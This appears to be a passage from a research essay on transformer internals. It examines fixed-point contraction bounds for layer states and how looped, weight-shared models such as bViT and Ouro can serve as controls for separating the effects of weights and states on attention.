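Fixed points could still be a useful approximation if an ordinary model's layers were similar enough. Suppose each layer's output differs by at most ε from that of one shared map F, and F is a contraction with factor c and fixed point h*. Each layer then changes the distance d from h* to at most

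c·d + ε.

Over many layers, this bound approaches ε/(1 − c). With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the state ends up within about 0.2 of h*. With c = 0.99, the bound is 10, which may be too large to be useful. An ordinary model also has few layers in which to approach h*. Even with no error, 28% of the starting distance remains after 12 layers with c = 0.9.

Raptor provides some evidence that errors within a phase are small, but the evidence for strong contraction is much weaker. Jacobs and colleagues fitted a linear map to the directions of DINOv2's states and found eigenvalues only just below 1 in magnitude, which suggests that c is close to 1.

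### Looped models as a control

A looped model can still help researchers study ordinary ones if weight sharing is the only difference between them. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) describes such a model, bViT, which replaces the separate blocks of a vision transformer with one block of the same architecture. If bViT applies this block as many times as the ordinary model has blocks, both perform the same number of operations in sequence.

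At a given depth, a model that shares weights has either fewer parameters or a wider block than one that doesn't, so Zhang and colleagues ran their 12-layer comparison both ways. In the Parcae comparison by Blayney and colleagues, both models have the same number of parameters, but one runs its middle layers about eight times and the other only once. The comparison shows that stages persist when layers are repeated, but it can't isolate the effect of sharing weights at a given depth.

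Such pairs can help separate the effects of weights and states. Layers 3 and 15 of an ordinary model have different weights and also receive different states, so either could explain why they attend to different tokens. If a looped layer behaves differently in loops 1 and 5, the change must come from the state, or from a step signal if the model has one, because the weights are the same in both loops.

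This comparison works only while the state is still changing between loops, because once it settles, each layer receives the same state every time. Ouro doesn't settle, yet its layers largely kept their own attention patterns over the first eight loops, so the weights seem to determine much of the attention pattern. If this also holds for ordinary transformers, their stages come largely from what each layer has learned to do, and a run of layers that barely change the state is not a reliable sign of what the next layer will do.
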